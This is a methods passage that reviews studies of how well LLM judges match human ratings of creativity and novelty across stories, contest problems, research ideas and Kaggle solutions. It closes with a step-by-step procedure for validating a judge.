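Tutone and colleagues tested seven automated scores on 200 short stories. They also had Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, rate each story on the same eleven qualities that their readers rated. The table gives average ratings out of 5 for five of those qualities.

| Quality | Readers, human stories | Readers, model stories | Judge, human stories | Judge, model stories |
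|---|---|---|---|---|
| Creativity | 3.16 | 3.27 | 4.90 | 5.00 |
| Originality | 3.13 | 3.18 | 4.68 | 5.00 |
| Novelty | 3.03 | 3.18 | 4.20 | 4.90 |
| Surprise | 3.20 | 3.07 | 4.77 | 4.90 |
| Usefulness | 3.03 | 3.12 | 3.53 | 4.07 |

All 100 model-written stories got a 5 for creativity. Five models wrote them, and a score that never varies can't rank the five.

Tutone and colleagues conclude that the judge favours AI-written stories. The creativity ratings are weak evidence of this, because the judge rated the models' stories 0.10 points above the human-written ones and the readers rated them 0.11 above. The novelty ratings are better evidence, with a gap of 0.70 points for the judge and 0.15 for the readers. The paper calls this bias "self-preference", but the judge was a Llama model and none of the five generators was. The judge seems to favour a style that models from different companies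 share.

On the human stories alone, the rank correlation (Kendall's tau) between the judge and the readers was 0.31 for elaboration, 0.23 for creativity and 0.01 for surprise. These correlations are low partly because the readers' ratings are noisy, which may limit even a perfectly accurate score to a correlation of about 0.44 with their averages. For normally distributed ratings, a tau of 0.23 corresponds to an ordinary correlation of about 0.35, not far below that limit. Noise could also hide a moderate correlation for surprise, but it can't explain the perfect marks.

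The crowding near 5 doesn't fully explain the weak correlations either. Among the human stories, the judge's ratings varied most for usefulness and novelty, with standard deviations of about 1.7 and 1.1, yet neither correlated significantly with the readers' ratings. Elaboration had the highest correlation, even though its standard deviation was only 0.4.

Two features of the prompt may also be causes. It defines usefulness as consistency with the initial request, but it contains only the story, not the premise the writer started from. Its scale also runs from "no evidence" of a quality at 1 to "clear, strong, unambiguous evidence" at 5. Almost any competent story has at least one creative passage, which a judge can use to justify a 5.

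Tutone and colleagues asked for each of the eleven ratings in a separate call, because the ratings were too much alike when a single prompt asked for all of them. Even so, the judge's creativity ratings correlated most strongly with its elaboration ratings and not at all with its surprise ratings, whereas the readers' creativity ratings correlated with their ratings of novelty, originality and surprise.

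### Contest problems

LLM judges can also fail to match people in fields where people disagree much less than they do about stories, such as setting problems for programming contests. Zhou and colleagues, whose AutoCode system writes contest problems, found correlations of up to 0.71 between experts' quality ratings. Two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, agreed with each other about as well, at 0.72, but the correlation between o3 and the experts was 0.07 for quality and 0.11 for novelty. A developer who had compared the two models only with each other would have thought that both worked as judges.

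Zhou and colleagues suggest that models and people treat novelty differently. The models mostly produced problems that combined known algorithms and required more complicated implementations, while the experts looked for original reasoning.

Difficulty, a cruder measure, matched the experts' quality ratings better than the judge did. Both the new problem's difficulty and its increase over the original's had correlations of up to 0.60 with those ratings. On the Codeforces rating scale, difficulty rose by an average of 498 points for novel problems and 108 for the others.

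Difficulty can help predict quality only if somebody knows the difficulty first. When a language model estimated it, the correlation with quality fell to about 0.18, only slightly higher than when the model judged quality directly. Broken problems also look hard, so difficulty is informative only after a validity check. It would also be a poor guide to beginners' exercises, because the hardest one is seldom the best for a beginner.

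### One changed word

Lu, Liu and colleagues, who compared creative and uncreative texts in three domains, asked a judge whether each solution to a household problem was "conventional", and then whether it was "unconventional". The judge gave contradictory verdicts on about 20% of the solutions. One of the two verdicts must be wrong in each of these cases, so the judge's average error rate over the two wordings is at least 10%, whatever the right answers are.

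The judge also put most solutions into the same category, although the paper's text and a figure caption give different categories. When it rated the same item three times, the ratings were consistent only 40% of the time. This figure may overstate the problem, since a change from 3 to 4 presumably counts as inconsistent. In another example, a judge lowered a paper's overall rating from 7 to 6 after taking into account the conference's 30% acceptance rate. The judge had no new information about the paper's content, so its ratings depended on how strict a standard it applied.

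The judge's ranking of film plots was much more informative than its verdicts. Lu, Liu and colleagues counted a plot as creative if the judge rated both its logic and its originality at 4 or more. Only 3 of the 300 plots passed, so 51% of the verdicts were correct, about the same as guessing. But the judge's average rating was 2.69 for the plots by people and 2.02 for those by models, with standard deviations of 0.76 and 0.55. If the ratings were normally distributed, a cut-off of 2.35 would classify about 70% of the plots correctly, close to the graduate students' 73% agreement with the labels. That estimate is a little optimistic because I chose the cut-off after seeing the averages, and the paper reports only its best judge, Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

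For machine-learning papers, even the ranking was poor. Accepted papers received an average rating of 2.84 and rejected ones 2.85. The judge's ratings of a paper's contribution had a correlation of 0.159 with the reviewers' ratings, and the highest correlation for any judge was 0.234. The judges rated the papers' introductions, while reviewers normally read the whole paper.

### Where judges came closer

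In the Kaggle study by Bhushan and colleagues, the three annotators compared 300 solutions with the agent's earlier attempts, using a rubric from 0 ("routine") to 4 ("transformational"). The rubric included examples, such as changing a learning rate for a score of 0. The LLM judges used the same rubric, with all the earlier attempts in the prompt.

| Score | Correlation with the human labels |
|---|---|
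| GPT-5 | 0.732 |
| GLM-5 | 0.703 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.700 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.685 |
| Embedding distance to the nearest earlier attempt | 0.637 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.544 |

The weakest judge did worse than the best embedding distance, and the 95% confidence intervals for GPT-5 (0.675 to 0.781) and the embedding distance (0.565 to 0.700) overlap slightly.

Bhushan and colleagues then tested GPT-5 for three biases. They defined the judge's error as its score minus the human label.

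- *Length.* With the human label held constant, the correlation between the error and the length of the solution was −0.03 for the agent's written plan and −0.07 for its code. Neither is significant.
- *Position.* Later attempts come with a longer history for the judge to read. The error was no larger for them and did not lean in either direction.
- *Own work.* GPT-5 rated solutions by Qwen3-32B 0.30 points higher than DeepSeek did, but its own solutions only 0.13 points higher. If DeepSeek is neutral, GPT-5 was stricter with itself.

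The test of whether GPT-5 favors its own work is the weakest of the three, because DeepSeek might have biases too. A more direct test would measure GPT-5's errors against the human labels separately for each generator.

In *Breaking Homogeneity*, Moon, Cho and colleagues (2026) studied whether giving a model varied characters to play makes its ideas more varied. One of their tests was a classic creativity task that asks for unusual uses of an everyday object, such as a fork or a tin can. Their judge was Qwen3.6-27B, which they checked by having it rate 139 uses that two people had already rated for a 2022 study by Stevenson and colleagues.

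For originality, the intraclass correlation was 0.568 between the judge's scores and the average of the two people's scores, and 0.677 between the two people. The judge's agreement was therefore 84% of the human figure for originality, compared with 66% for surprise and 58% for utility.

The 84% is slightly inflated because an average of two people is less noisy than one person, and so easier to agree with. Compared with each person separately, the judge's agreement averaged 0.53, or 78% of the human figure.

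The same judge did badly on general chat answers. About 25 people rated each of 750 answers, and the judge's rank correlation with their averages was 0.158. Moon and colleagues point out that the judge was within one point of the rounded human average 84% of the time. But a judge that always gave a 4 would probably have done better, because only four of the 750 answers had an average of 2 or less.

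Wang and colleagues generated research ideas from sets of eight papers and had three PhD students rate 20 of the ideas with the same rubrics as the LLM judges. The judges' scores correlated with the students' average ratings at 0.307 for quality, 0.680 for novelty against the supplied papers, and 0.504 for novelty against the wider literature. With only 20 ideas, the 95% confidence intervals are about −0.16 to 0.66, 0.34 to 0.86, and 0.08 to 0.77.

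The judge that had reached 0.680 got 0.166 in a larger test on 277 ideas from RINoBench, a benchmark with its own reference scores for novelty. The confidence interval runs from about 0.05 to 0.28, so chance is unlikely to explain the difference. The best of six versions of GPT-5.6 reached 0.213.

### Comparing a judge with one more person

These correlations are hard to compare because some groups of raters were much noisier than others. A fairer standard is how well one more rater of the same kind would have matched the group's average. This follows from the formula for the noise ceiling, with a person in place of the automated score:

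expected correlation for one more rater = √(r × R)

r is the reliability of one rater and R is the reliability of the group's average. For the Kaggle solutions, the annotators' agreement (Krippendorff's alpha) was 0.724. The Spearman-Brown formula gives 0.887 for the average of three, so a fourth annotator's scores would have correlated with that average at about √(0.724 × 0.887), or 0.80. The other estimates in the table are just as rough, since the studies measured agreement in different ways.

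| What the judge rated | Judge | One more rater |
|---|---|---|
| Kaggle solutions, novelty against earlier attempts | 0.73 | 0.80 |
| Unusual uses, originality | 0.57 | 0.74 |
| Unusual uses, surprise | 0.52 | 0.84 |
| Unusual uses, utility | 0.41 | 0.76 |
| Research ideas, novelty against supplied papers | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| Research ideas, novelty against the wider literature | 0.50 | 0.22 |
| Research ideas, quality | 0.31 | 0.61 |
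| Chat answers, quality | 0.16 | 0.2 to 0.3 |
| Contest problems, quality | 0.07 | about 0.7 |

The judge beat the extra rater only on the novelty of research ideas, where the sample was tiny. For novelty against the wider literature, the students' ratings correlated with each other at only 0.143 on average. Matching the average of three people who barely agree is not a demanding test. For contest problems, the experts clearly shared a standard, and the judge's ratings almost completely failed to match it.

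The chat answers look different on this scale. The judge reached only a quarter of the reported ceiling, but a single rater from such a noisy group would not have done very well either.

### Why some judges do better

Comparing outputs instead of rating them one at a time seems to help a judge assess novelty when the prompt contains the items that novelty is measured against. The Kaggle judge compared each solution with earlier ones and did well. The judges in the contest study presumably compared problems with each other, since the study used Elo ratings, which chess uses to rank players from the results of individual games. Those judges failed, and deciding which of two new problems is more novel still requires knowledge of the problems that already exist. Of the two judges that gave absolute ratings, the story judge failed, but the judge of unusual uses gave decent originality ratings.

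Access to the right material explains more of the results. The Kaggle judge had every earlier attempt in its prompt, and the best judge of research ideas had the supplied papers. The story judge was not given the premise, and the judges of machine-learning papers were given only the introductions. The results on unusual uses also fit, since any model's training data covers what people normally do with a fork. RINoBench does not fit, because its prompt also includes related papers.

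A rubric with examples probably helps a little. When Bhushan and colleagues removed the examples from GPT-5's prompt, its correlation with the annotators fell from 0.732 to 0.684. Removing the rules for borderline cases gave 0.699, and removing the step-by-step procedure gave 0.712. But a rubric doesn't guarantee agreement with people, since the story judge also had definitions and a described scale.

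**A narrow range of outputs** lowers any correlation. If a judge has a correlation of r with people on a varied sample, then on a sample with a fraction u of the original spread it will have about

r × u / √(1 − r² + r² × u²)

With r = 0.64 and u = 0.5, the formula gives 0.38. Moon and colleagues mention that the chat answers were mostly good, which must have lowered the judge's correlation. But for this alone to lower it from 0.64 to 0.16, the spread would have to shrink to about a fifth of its original size. People also still agreed with each other despite the narrow range, with a correlation of 0.62 between two halves of the crowd on the same answers. The formula matters more for anyone who tests a judge on a mixture of excellent and terrible exercises and then uses that judge to compare two decent generators.

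Favouritism towards the judge's own model family explains little here. The story judge gave every generator perfect marks although none came from its family, and GPT-5 was, if anything, strict when judging its own outputs. A general preference for model-written text is a bigger concern, but judges don't always show it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet rated people's film plots above the models', while the story judge did the opposite. The plots and stories came from different writers and different generations of models, so we can't say which of these differences mattered. An untested judge is a bad way to decide whether people or models are more creative.

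Newer and larger judges generally do better, and several of the failures involve older models such as GPT-4o and Llama 3.3. But size and age don't fully explain the results, since GPT-5.6 reached only 0.31 on the quality of research ideas and 0.21 on RINoBench, while the much smaller Qwen3.6-27B did reasonably well at judging the originality of unusual uses.

I think LLM judges do best when they can answer by comparing two texts, and worst when the answer depends on a reader's reaction or an expert's taste. For example, Lee and colleagues used a judge to sort mathematics solutions by approach, and it matched human labels on 85% of the pairs. Agreement between judges shows a similar split. On research ideas, three judges from different companies had an intraclass correlation of 0.65 for novelty against the supplied papers. For quality, three judges had only 0.20, which rose to 0.55 when Wang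 and colleagues ignored constant differences in strictness. The same judge should therefore rate both generators in a comparison.

### Accepting or rejecting a judge

The procedure below assumes a sample of human ratings collected as in the section on validating scores.

1. **Ask a question that the prompt can answer.** For the novelty of an exercise, include the five nearest textbook exercises and ask whether any of them requires the same program. Don't ask how creative the exercise is.
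2. **Split the rated sample in half.** Choose the judge and the wording on one half and report the results on the other. Otherwise, the best of many prompts will look better than it is.
3. **Try outputs with known answers.** A1 and A2 should get the same novelty score, since A2 only rewords A1. B should get zero when its textbook original is in the prompt, and D should fail a utility check. A judge that gets these wrong needs a new prompt before anyone pays for more ratings.
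4. **Look at the spread.** If most outputs get the same rating, the judge can't rank them. This alone would have ruled out the story judge.
5. **Repeat and reword.** Run the judge three times, reverse the yes-or-no question, and swap the order of any two outputs that it compares. Half the rate of contradictions is a lower limit on its average error rate.
6. **Compare it with cheaper scores and with a person.** The judge should beat embedding distance, text length and, for contest problems, difficulty. To replace a human rater, it should also match the estimate for one more rater. A judge that beats the cheap scores but not the person can still choose which outputs people should read.
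7. **Check the errors for each generator separately.** Subtract the human rating from the judge's rating and average the differences by generator.

A judge can pass the first six steps and still rank two generators, P and Q, wrongly. Suppose its ratings have a correlation of 0.8 with people's ratings within each generator's outputs, but it rates everything P writes half a point too high because of P's style. If P leads Q by 0.3 in the judge's ratings, people would put Q ahead by 0.2. The correlations within each generator don't reveal this, because adding a constant to all of P's ratings doesn't change their order.

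We can correct for the bias by subtracting the judge's average error on each generator's outputs from that generator's average rating. The number of human ratings limits the precision of this correction. If the errors have a standard deviation of one point and people rated 100 outputs from each generator, the corrected gap between two generators has a margin of error of about 0.28 points. Confirming a smaller lead takes more human ratings, however many outputs the judge has scored.

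The tests need repeating whenever the judge, the generators or the kind of output changes. Qwen3.6-27B judged ideas for using a tin can passably but chat answers poorly, and a teacher could not have predicted from either result how well it would judge exercises.
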